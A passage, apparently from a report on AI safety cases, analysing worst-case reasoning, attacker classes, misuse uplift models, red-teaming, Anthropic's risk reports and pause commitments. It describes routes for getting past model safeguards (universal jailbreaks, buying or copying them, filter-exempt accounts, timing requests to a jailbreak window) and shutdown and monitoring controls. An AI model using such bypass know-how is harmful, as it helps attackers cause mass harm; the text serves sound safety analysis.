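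If a misaligned model already exists and can plan, it can look for whichever harmful action its developers have failed to prevent, so blocking nine of its ten options may do little good. Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse this situation with uncertainty about which model training will produce. A developer who assumes that training will produce the worst possible model needs evidence that such models are common. Assuming that a capable misaligned model will choose its most harmful action requires much less evidence, mainly that the model can find that action.

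### Which attackers does the worst case cover?

If a safety case must cover every conceivable attacker, the worst case is nearly always total failure, because someone with unlimited time can try every phrasing and someone with unlimited money can bribe the staff. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) sets a standard like this, counting an AI system as safe only if no possible input can lead it to cause a catastrophe, and concludes that no highly capable system can meet it. Even if that is right, a standard that every such system fails can't help a manager choose between a careful design and a careless one.

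The usual remedy is to state an attacker class. Different fields set its limits in different ways.

Cryptographers limit the attacker's computation. In a typical proof, the attacker may use any method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The proof shows that the chance of success is negligible, which means it eventually shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length. An attacker who guesses a trillion 128-bit keys a second for a year has roughly a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of finding the right one. With no time limit, the same attacker could try every key and would be certain to find the right one.

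Because this class leaves the method open, it includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This partly solves the skylight problem, in which the worst case covers only the options on the analyst's list. However, the proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard for the whole class, and it doesn't cover a thief who steals the key from a drawer.

Nuclear engineers limit the events a plant must withstand by defining a design basis, a set of justified worst cases such as the largest credible tsunami (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). A design basis threat similarly limits the attackers a plant must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version for power reactors describes attackers with military training who are willing to kill and to die, and who may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The details,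 including how many attackers a plant must repel, are not public.

For AI developers, RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five operational capacity levels, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. It was written about theft of model weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model, but its budgets can also be applied to the earlier filter example. Suppose that each account costs an attacker $20 and allows five tries before a ban, so $1,000 buys 250 tries. To keep the chance of even one success at about 1% against that budget, the filter can miss no more than 1 harmful request in 25,000. With that filter, and assuming that misses are independent, the levels compare as follows:

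| RAND's level | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one capable person for several days | $1,000 | 250 | 1% |
| 2 | one capable person for several weeks | $10,000 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 3 | ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million | 250,000 | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills for a year | $10 million | 2.5 million | nearly 100% |
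| 5 | 1,000 experts for years | $1 billion | 250 million | nearly 100% |

A claim about level 1 is useful because the developer might or might not meet it, and can see what a better filter or a more expensive account would achieve. But it gives no assurance about level 3, where the same filter barely helps. If the claim covers all five levels, the bound is close to 1 and hardly changes however much the developer improves the filter.

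RAND's levels and the design basis threat have no proof that covers every method, unlike the cryptographers' class. Someone still has to work out what ten professionals could do in several months, and may overlook something.

Limits also leave the dangers beyond them uncovered. US nuclear regulations do not require a power company to defend its reactors against attacks by an enemy of the United States. That may be sensible, since the country has an army to do so, but showing that a plant meets its design basis threat does not show that it could withstand such an attack. Natural hazards can exceed the design basis as well. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the one its operator had planned for.

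Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate resilience to threats within the design basis from resilience to threats beyond it, which may be complete surprises or known threats that somebody dismissed as not credible. They consider the second kind harder to achieve, and note that extra resources for it can make a system more expensive and less well suited to the threats within the design basis. A safety case can at least explain how the developer would detect an attacker from outside the class, limit the damage and recover.

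A developer could also choose the class of attackers to fit the defences it already has. The company with the filter might test it, find that it stops attackers with $1,000 but not those with $10,000, and then limit its claim to the first group. The claim would be true, but to make it useful, the company would have to show that attackers with more money are unlikely to want what the system can do, or that something else will stop them.

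### What caution costs

Assuming the worst can keep a safe and useful system out of service. In the release example, the company expects a 90% chance that no serious attack will come, in which case holding the system back costs it $10 million. There seem to be no good figures on how often AI developers hold back safe systems for this reason, so the overall loss is unknown.

Sniedovich gives an example of how expensive assuming the worst case can be. A public facility can choose among five levels of protection against natural disasters. The highest costs $12 million and prevents all damage. The next costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four of the five scenarios, but allows $7 million of damage in the most severe. Counting both protection and damage, the worst-case cost is $12 million for the highest level and $13 million for the next, so the highest is the minimax choice. With it,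 the facility pays $6 million more in four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth. The highest level has a lower expected cost than the next only if the probability of the most severe scenario is above 6/7. Sniedovich fairly compares the extra cost to an insurance premium, but most people would want to know how likely the damage is before paying one.

Holding a system back can also do harm. The security expert Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, complains that worst-case thinking covers only half of the cost-benefit equation. The release table has this fault because it gives holding back a payoff of 0 in both states. Suppose customers who can't get the system might turn to a more dangerous one, for a payoff of −25. The worst payoffs become −20, −8 and −25, so maximin now picks the restricted release, at −8. A developer who considers the worst case of releasing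 a system should also consider the worst case of holding it back.

Effort may also go to the most damaging threat at the expense of the rest, because a worst-case score depends only on the largest harm. If one threat could cause $100 million of damage and another $90 million, eliminating the second leaves the score at $100 million, even if that threat is common and cheap to eliminate.

Bloomfield and Rushby see something like this in the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. They think the pledges concentrate on catastrophes that malicious users might cause with future systems, without explaining how those cases were chosen. They would add representative everyday risks, such as systems that do a job slightly worse than the people they replace, because small harms can become intolerable at a vast scale. A fault that injured one user in ten million would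 look trivial in testing, but with a billion users it would injure a hundred people.

Cautious evaluations may also raise so many false alarms that people start ignoring them. Suppose 2 of 100 AI systems are dangerous, and an evaluation built on worst-case assumptions flags both, along with half of the 98 safe ones. Only 2 of its 51 warnings are correct. A manager who has overruled twenty false warnings may well overrule the next, which could be real. If the evaluation flagged every system, its warnings would give no information about which systems are dangerous. It is unclear how much this has happened with AI evaluations, but the risk is a reason to report how likely a worst case is, when that can be estimated, as well as how bad it would be.

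Hitch thought that analysts spent too much time looking for the best rule for choosing between unsatisfactory options, and advised them to invent a better option instead. In the release example, the company might be able to release the system only to customers whose identity it has checked. Suppose the payoff would be 8 if there is no serious attack and 1 if there is. This plan would have the best worst payoff (1), the highest expected payoff (7.3) and the smallest maximum regret (2), so the company would not have to decide which of the three rules is right.

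## How have AI misuse safety cases modelled attackers?

RobotCorp left the misuse half of its safety case to another team. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a team might write. In it, a fictional developer has an AI assistant that would give real help with large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities and bans users who keep misbehaving. The case has to show that, with these safeguards, the expected harm the assistant adds is below some threshold, such as a number of deaths per year.

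Clymer also led the 2024 proposal that assumed some users would pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. The newer case mostly replaces that assumption with averages over a narrow class of attackers, who are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer separately claims that the assistant could not raise the risk above the threshold in any other way, such as by helping professionals, but supports this claim only with experts' reading of capability tests.

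### The uplift formula

Uplift is the extra risk that the assistant adds to what attackers could do without it. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year and D the expected damage per success. Let p(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of the times that novices invest. The risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral is the success probability averaged over those times. The developer works out R with the success curve for the guarded assistant, and again with the curve for no assistant:

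uplift = R(guarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for the case with no assistant, but their printed formula for the risk in that case uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, because in their model an assistant with safeguards never helps attackers more than one without them, so the printed formula could never give an uplift above zero.

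To get the curve for the guarded assistant, experts first estimate the curve for an unguarded one, and a red team then measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by using up attackers' time. Suppose a novice makes two harmful requests a day, and the safeguards add three-quarters of a day to each. Sixty requests then take 75 days instead of 30, so the novice needs 75 days to reach the success probability of 30 unguarded days. A novice who stops after 60 days reaches only the success probability of 24 unguarded days.

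As an example of the whole calculation, suppose novices make 50 attempts a year. Of these, 80% are brief (perhaps a month) and 20% are long (perhaps a year), with these probabilities of success:

| Attempt | No assistant | Guarded assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Long | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Leaving out the damage and counting only successes per year:

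- no assistant: 50 × (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.14
- guarded assistant: 50 × (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.03) = 0.38

The uplift is 0.24 extra successes per year, or about one every four years. If every attempt were long, the uplift would be 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 per year.

The 80/20 split plays the same role as the logs in the filter example. It is a scheduler for one of the attackers' decisions, how long to persist, and the uplift of 1.0 is the worst case for that decision. If the threshold were 0.5 successes a year, the developer would pass on the average but fail on the worst case. If a share q of attempts are long, the uplift is 0.05 + 0.95q, which is below 0.5 when q is below 47%. A developer who can't defend the 20% figure might still be able to defend the claim that the share is below 47%.

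An analyst looking for the worst case has to find the time at which the gap between the two curves is widest. This isn't always the time the most persistent attacker would spend, because someone willing to spend twenty years might well succeed with or without the assistant, and would then add nothing to the uplift.

### Estimates, bounds and assumptions

The inputs to the formula have very different standing:

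| Input | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | estimated, then held fixed | experts' judgement |
| Time that novices invest | estimated probabilities | experts' judgement |
| Damage per success | estimated average | experts' judgement |
| Success with no assistant | estimated probability | experts' judgement |
| Success with an unguarded assistant | estimated probability | experts' judgement and capability tests |
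| Time needed to get past the safeguards | conservative bound | red team |
| Harmful requests per day | fixed, meant as an upper bound | threat modelling and capability tests |
| Which requests novices make, and in what order | fixed assumption: the same as with an unguarded assistant | experts' judgement |
| When attempts happen | fixed assumption: independent and evenly spread over the year | experts' judgement |
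| Who attacks | fixed assumption: novices only | experts' judgement and capability tests |

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formula, "some of which are false", and say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. They also want the experts to make conservative estimates. But whether a high or low estimate is conservative depends on where it enters the formula.

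The success probability with no assistant is an example. The formula subtracts the risk without the assistant, so pessimistic estimates of this probability make the assistant look safer. Doubling both figures in the first column of the worked example, to 0.002 and 0.02, would reduce the uplift from 0.24 to 0.1.

Clymer and colleagues want an upper bound on the number of requests per day. This is cautious when the number determines how many answers a red-teamer may extract with one jailbreak before the developer patches it. In the time calculation, however, an upper bound can overstate how much the safeguards delay attackers. If novices really make one request a day, 30 days of work involve 30 requests, and the safeguards add 22.5 days. Assuming two requests a day raises the estimate to 45 days.

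### Attackers who adapt

The formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, but an assistant known to be useful might tempt more people to try. If attempts rose from 50 to 80 a year with the same mix, the risk with the assistant would be 80 × 0.0076 = 0.61, and the uplift would nearly double to 0.47. The formula could also overstate the uplift, because it counts a ban only as lost time, while the developer reports the worst users to the police, which may deter some people altogether.

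Spreading attempts evenly over the year rules out attackers who wait for a good moment, like the patient attacker in Brown and Cox's example. Suppose a jailbreak works for one month of the year and raises a brief attempt's chance of success from 0.002 to 0.01. If the 40 brief attempts are evenly spread, about three fall in that month, and the expected number of successes is 0.11. If all 40 novices wait for the jailbreak, the expected number is 0.4. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, but they assume that the release doesn't change the number or spacing of attempts.

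The average number of successes can be calculated without assuming that attempts are independent. If they are independent, an average of 0.38 successes a year means about a 32% chance of at least one. If attempts succeeded or failed together, there might be 19 successes in one year out of fifty and none in the other 49. The average would still be 0.38, and the formula would give the same risk unless the experts raised the damage per success to allow for several attacks at once. A developer with a threshold in expected harm can therefore tolerate some dependence between attempts. The more serious problem is that one attacker can improve the others' chances, for example by posting a jailbreak online, which raises the average.

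The formula also assumes that every novice uses the assistant, even if the safeguards make it useless to them. Suppose refusals and bans waste so much of brief attackers' time that their chance of success falls to 0.0005, below the 0.001 they would have had alone. The formula counts this reduction as a benefit, so the uplift drops to 50 × (0.8 × −0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.18. If those novices notice that the assistant isn't helping and go back to working without it, the benefit disappears and the uplift is 0.2. A cautious analyst would give each attacker the better of the two curves.

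Some attackers may go to a different assistant instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies, and warns that attackers refused by one model could look for another. It therefore matters whether "no assistant" means none from this developer or none from any developer. If a rival's assistant already gives novices success probabilities of 0.002 and 0.03, a developer can say that its own equally helpful assistant adds nothing. The rival can say the same, although the two together add 0.24 successes a year to a world with neither. Anthropic deals with this in its risk reports by rating both the risk that its systems add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

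### A red team in place of the novices

Only one input, the time needed to get past the safeguards, comes from watching people attack them. The developer can't hire real attackers, so it claims that its red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, have at least the same resources and are trying hard.

Most of the evidence for this concerns incentives. The developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus each time the estimated risk rises, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Members of the public can also take part, and are paid only for requests they get the model to answer. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on the black market, and after each submission they learn how good the answer was. Real novices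 would have to make requests in the order their project needs, and nobody would tell them how good the answers were.

The developer doesn't ban red-teamers who get caught, because that would slow the test down. Instead, it adds to their recorded time an estimate of how long they would have needed to regain access after a ban. A separate team produces this estimate by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

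These are good reasons to think that a typical red-teamer outperforms a typical novice, but weaker reasons to think that a small red team outperforms a large number of users. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 5% chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. The chance that at least one of them finds one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If 10,000 users each have a 0.1% chance, one-fiftieth of a red-teamer's, the chance that at least one of them finds one is above 99.99%.

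This matters because jailbreaks are easy to copy. Suppose one red-teamer in ten finds a jailbreak within a day and the others need a hundred days. The formula then treats a tenth of novices as quick, but once one of them posts the jailbreak online, the rest can be just as quick by copying it. Clymer and colleagues recognise that more people search for jailbreaks after release, so they have the red team continue during deployment and look for jailbreaks wherever novices might find them. Whether this works depends on how fast the developer responds, which the next section covers.

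They describe the result as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution if a case depends heavily on the model's details. They also think this kind of case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, since the attacker may finish before the developer notices.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

The website for Clymer and colleagues' formula lets readers try example inputs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked experts to estimate real ones. In a project led by SaferAI, they built nine models of cyber misuse, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers cover all five of RAND's levels. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common and those where AI seemed likely to help, so the nine models cover only a selection of attacks, and the sum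 of their risks isn't the total risk.

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so P(success) is itself the product of the probabilities of each step succeeding, given that the previous steps worked. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase P(success). For example, if an attack has four steps with a probability of 0.5 each, P(success) is 0.0625, but if AI raises each probability to 0.6, P(success) more than doubles to about 0.13.

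Murray and colleagues arrange the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which other quantities each quantity's probability distribution depends on. The arrows start from an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking ability. A higher score can change any of the four factors, including how many people attack and how often, both of which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed.

The two projects also treat safeguards in opposite ways. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have got past its safeguards or because they use a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. This is a worst-case assumption in a calculation that otherwise uses estimated probabilities. Their models can therefore show how much a more capable system would increase the risk, but not how much better safeguards would reduce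 it.

Human experts made the estimates for one of the nine models. The project approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The full set for this model would have required 50 estimates from each expert, so the project used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the rest. One human expert checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values.

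The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. Only the disagreement over quantities grew as the AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability can't exceed 1. If one expert puts the chance of success at 0.2, no other expert's estimate can be more than five times higher, but one expert can easily expect a hundred times as many attackers as another.

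The simulated experts had the same weakness. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, never mixing different experts' estimates in the same run. The results had a long upper tail. With the human estimates, the average risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. Whether expected harm exceeded a threshold would therefore depend mostly on the experts who gave the highest estimates.

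Two of the four factors, the number of attackers and the number of attempts, result directly from people's decisions, and they are among the inputs the experts agreed on least. Assuming the worst doesn't help, because neither number has an obvious maximum. But the developer in the earlier example could calculate a break-even point, as in the marshals example, by working out how many attempts a year would make the claim false. With a threshold of 0.5 successes a year, that is 104 attempts if the 80/20 split is right (0.5 / 0.0048) and 25 if every attempt is long.

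Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models with AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. One expert estimated a value three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. This error would have been hard to spot if the expert had given only a verbal judgement.

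### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 is a real developer's argument about its own systems. Its misuse section covers individuals and small groups with limited resources who want help with a particular kind of catastrophic attack. The section doesn't estimate how many people will try or how likely they are to succeed, although Anthropic's safety policy page says such reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic admits it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skills. It concludes that its models' contribution to the risk is "very low but not negligible", which readers could interpret as very different probabilities, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "a serious possibility".

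The February report instead lists eight routes that an attacker might take, one of them blacked out, and judges most of them in words rather than numbers. The company thinks the most likely route is finding a universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search. Less likely routes include discovering a jailbreak oneself, buying one, exploiting an account that is exempt from the filters, and stealing the model. Judging the routes separately can understate what a determined attacker could do, because someone who fails on one route can try another.

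For some of these routes, Anthropic reasons from people's incentives. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can sell it to an attacker or report it to the company for up to $45,000. Anthropic thinks a sale is unlikely, partly because it would also require that no buyer report the jailbreak, and it watches black markets for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than the reward. This is close to what the National Research Council's committee wanted in 2008, which was for the analysis to produce judgements about people's decisions instead of taking them as inputs.

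Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's expectation that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly would be of little use to them. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months, although fixing the ones that researchers had reported privately took longer than it had hoped. But even if jailbreaks are rarely available, a patient attacker could save up questions and ask them all while one works. Anthropic accepts that a single session might be enough to produce a useful plan, and says that it would be less confident in its safeguards if so.

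Anthropic observes some attackers directly. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. These are case studies of notable operations, so they can't be used to estimate an attempt rate. They also leave out attackers whom the company missed and those who used another developer's model.

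Anthropic's next risk report, from August, does contain probabilities, for well-resourced groups attempting something more difficult. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets them out in a detailed review. Each group has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a group that succeeds has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of the result being used, mostly on purpose. Multiplying these gives, for one group:

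- lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000
- highest: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

The totals in the August report range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. The highest figure is 400 times the lowest. A factor of 10 comes from uncertainty about whether an attempt succeeds, and the remaining factor of 40 comes from uncertainty about whether groups will try and whether anyone will use the result.

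thezvi finds the probabilities for trying and for use too low, asks how many groups there are, and argues that groups would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. If that is right, multiplying separate averages gives too low an answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the attack is hard, with 1% for both trying and succeeding, or easier, with 10% for both. The average chance of a successful attempt is then (0.01² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.00505. Multiplying the two averages, 0.055 × 0.055, gives only 0.0030.

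The August report also disclosed that traffic from some of Anthropic's contractors had bypassed the filters for almost a year. According to thezvi, this happened because the traffic carried a label meant for internal use, and it affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. An attacker among those people would not have needed a jailbreak. The traffic was already bypassing the filters when Anthropic published its February report, which said the filters might sometimes be down but that this would be rare. The August report changed February's rating from "very low" to "low".

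## How should a developer's own future decisions be treated?

The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues also depends on what the developer does after release. One claim is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Another is that the safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as people use the assistant. The main evidence for both claims is the developer's own stated policy.

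The other support for the second claim is that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. This leaves out the company itself, which has the ability and may have a motive, since filters cost money and annoy customers. The developer's decision to weaken a safeguard is therefore an unmodelled choice, in the sense that the case omits the option altogether.

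The case also has a logical gap. Its argument that risk will stay below the threshold depends on the safeguards staying in place and the developer following its policies. The case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place, but none that the developer will follow its policies. The one-month claim comes closest, but it belongs to the part of the argument that already assumes the developer follows them.

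Even the start of the month is unclear. In the paper's summary, the month begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, but in the full version it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. Under the full version, the system could therefore stay above the threshold for a month without the developer breaching the policy.

### Three months to cross the threshold

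Clymer and colleagues call one month an arbitrary choice that stands in for however long a cautious developer expects to need. To test whether it is short enough, they simulate novices beginning their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment in the simulation, someone releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. They run the simulation many times and record how the rate of successful attacks changes.

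The rate climbs gradually because an attempt takes months. A novice who is halfway through keeps the chance of success they have built up so far, and that chance then grows faster with the unguarded assistant's help. With the example's inputs, risk crosses the threshold after three months and later levels off above it.

If the correction takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the problem. If the developer needs ten weeks, even with the red team still searching, it will notice about two weeks too late.

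Even a quick correction can't undo the answers the assistant has already given, so a novice who has most of them may still succeed. RobotCorp has a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing challenges to their claim that the company can take its agent down: the time between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products, since switching off the agent doesn't stop a robot that is already running its code.

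### A probability of failing to act

The simulation shows that the developer has time to act, but not that it will. Suppose a universal jailbreak appears. If the developer acts in time, risk stays at 0.2 of the threshold, and if it doesn't, risk rises to 5 times the threshold. Let q be the probability that it fails to act. The expected risk, as a multiple of the threshold, is

0.2(1 − q) + 5q = 0.2 + 4.8q

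This is at most 1 when q is at most 1/6, or about 17%. In a worst-case reading, the developer's decision is a nondeterministic choice, and we assume the more harmful option. The risk is then 5 times the threshold, so the claim fails however conscientious the developer has been.

The limit on q depends heavily on the harm from inaction. If failing to act left risk at 50 times the threshold, q could be no more than 1.6%. The developer may also have to act more than once. If it has an independent 5% chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one failure in four occasions is 18.5%, which is above 1/6.

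Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release, and such drills would provide some evidence about q. If q were 1/6 or higher, the chance of 17 successful drills in a row would be below 5%. To support a limit of 1.6% equally well, the developer would need about 185 in a row. But drills mainly measure whether staff can restrict access. Managers know that a drill won't lose them any customers, so drills are weaker evidence about what managers would do in a real emergency.

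### Can anyone predict their own choice?

Some people object to giving q any value at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. Philosophers have a more general version of this objection, which Isaac Levi summed up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi, in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), and Wolfgang Spohn, in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), held that people cannot assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

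One of their arguments concerns bets, which many theorists use to define degrees of belief. Suppose restricting access would cost a company $5 million, and someone offers it an even-money bet that it will do so. With $6 million at stake, the company can accept, restrict access and finish $1 million ahead. With $6 at stake, winning wouldn't cover the cost of restricting access, so the company turns the bet down. The odds are the same, but the company's answer depends on the size of the bet, so it doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is to restrict access.

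They also argued that such a probability would be useless. In the earlier release example, the expected payoff is 7 for releasing to everyone and 4.6 for the restricted release, whether the manager thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to release to everyone. Levi added that if she were certain of choosing rationally, she would have to give every inferior option a probability of 0, which would leave her nothing to decide.

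Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), found that the arguments about bets and usefulness did not establish the conclusion. Alan Hájek defended the opposite view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Each argument has a plausible reply. Even if a bet changes someone's decision, they may have had an expectation beforehand. A probability that doesn't help with one choice may help with another, such as whether to hire a night shift in case the company restricts access. And a manager who admits that she sometimes chooses badly can give every option some probability.

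A safety case can mostly avoid this dispute, because Levi and Spohn were concerned with options that someone is weighing now. A developer that signs a safety case in December isn't yet deciding how to respond to a jailbreak that appears in April. The people who write the case may also be different from those who make the later decision. A safety team can predict what executives will do, just as it could for any other group.

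*Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, describes Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never get round to writing the review if he accepted. He could accept and write it, which would be best, but Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to accept, because he wouldn't write it. A developer that deploys a system because it could respond within a month, when it probably won't, makes the same mistake as the professor would by accepting. A claim about how much harm will occur requires a prediction of what the developer will do.

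Amodei's point still matters for how a developer uses the prediction. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of ignoring its own alarm can often reduce that chance straight away, for example by giving someone outside the sales team the authority to restrict access. An engineer who estimates a 10% chance that a bearing will seize may have to accept that risk or buy another bearing.

### The outside reviewer

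Levi and Spohn's arguments don't apply to an outside reviewer, who isn't making the developer's decision. The reviewer can estimate q from the developer's record, what it would lose by acting and who makes the final decision. This is usually easier than estimating an attacker's behaviour, because the developer can share its records and let the reviewer interview its staff.

The developer may react to the estimate, as attackers may react to a published forecast. A company told that its regulator assumes a 5% chance of failure might relax, while one told 30% might work to prove the regulator wrong. The reviewer also has few real emergencies to learn from, and those may have happened under different managers.

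Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for two kinds of outside review. In certain cases, reviewers must assess the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports and publish their disagreements. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The second review is more useful for estimating q, though it covers procedures rather than results. A record of carrying out many small duties on time may also be weak evidence of whether the company would withdraw a profitable product.

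### Five ways to treat one rule

After any change, RobotCorp's agent may not merge code until it passes a new validation. A safety case could treat this rule in at least five ways:

| Treatment | What RobotCorp would claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Staff will revalidate the agent after every change | The only evidence may be the promise |
| Condition of the claim | Harm stays below the limit as long as staff revalidate after every change | The claim gives no assurance once somebody skips a check |
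| Technical lock | The agent can't merge code until the new version passes | Somebody may remove the lock, or it may miss a change |
| Legal duty | Skipping the check would break the law | The company may accept the penalty |
| Probability | Staff skip the check after a stated share of changes | The share may rise when it matters most |

Making the rule a condition of the safety case is the most honest option if nobody knows how staff will behave, and managers can then see exactly when the case no longer applies. But RobotCorp's top-level claim has no such condition, so the company would have to weaken the claim or find evidence that staff will follow the rule.

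A lock could allow the agent to merge only while its digital fingerprint matches that of the version that passed. Any change to the fingerprint would then cancel the permission, even if every employee forgot the rule. The lock would not detect a change that the model's supplier made without altering anything RobotCorp could see. The case would also have to list who can override the lock, since the decision whether to override it replaces the decision whether to revalidate.

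OpenAI has introduced mechanisms of this kind for its own research, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out its safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Another mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The automatic stop doesn't depend on a manager's decision, at least until someone changes the system. The 35-second stop does, and managers could still spend three weeks deciding whether to give the instruction.

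To use a probability, RobotCorp could consult its records. Suppose the agent changes once in the three months. The probability of unacceptable harm is 1 in 20,000 if staff revalidate it and 1 in 500 if they don't, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If staff skipped the check after 4 of the last 200 changes, or 2%, the probability of harm is

0.98 × 1/20,000 + 0.02 × 1/500 = 0.000089

This is just under the limit. But suppose all four lapses were among the 20 changes made in the last week before a delivery. If the next change also comes in such a week, the relevant rate is 20%, and the probability of harm is 0.00044, more than four times the limit. The 2% average doesn't show that the developer's choice depends on the delivery date, much as the burglar alarm's average didn't show the effect of the choice of door.

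### Anthropic's pause commitment

A commitment's value as evidence depends partly on how easily the developer can change it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

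Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

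- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

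Anthropic does not promise to delay in the middle case, where some capable competitors are careless. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

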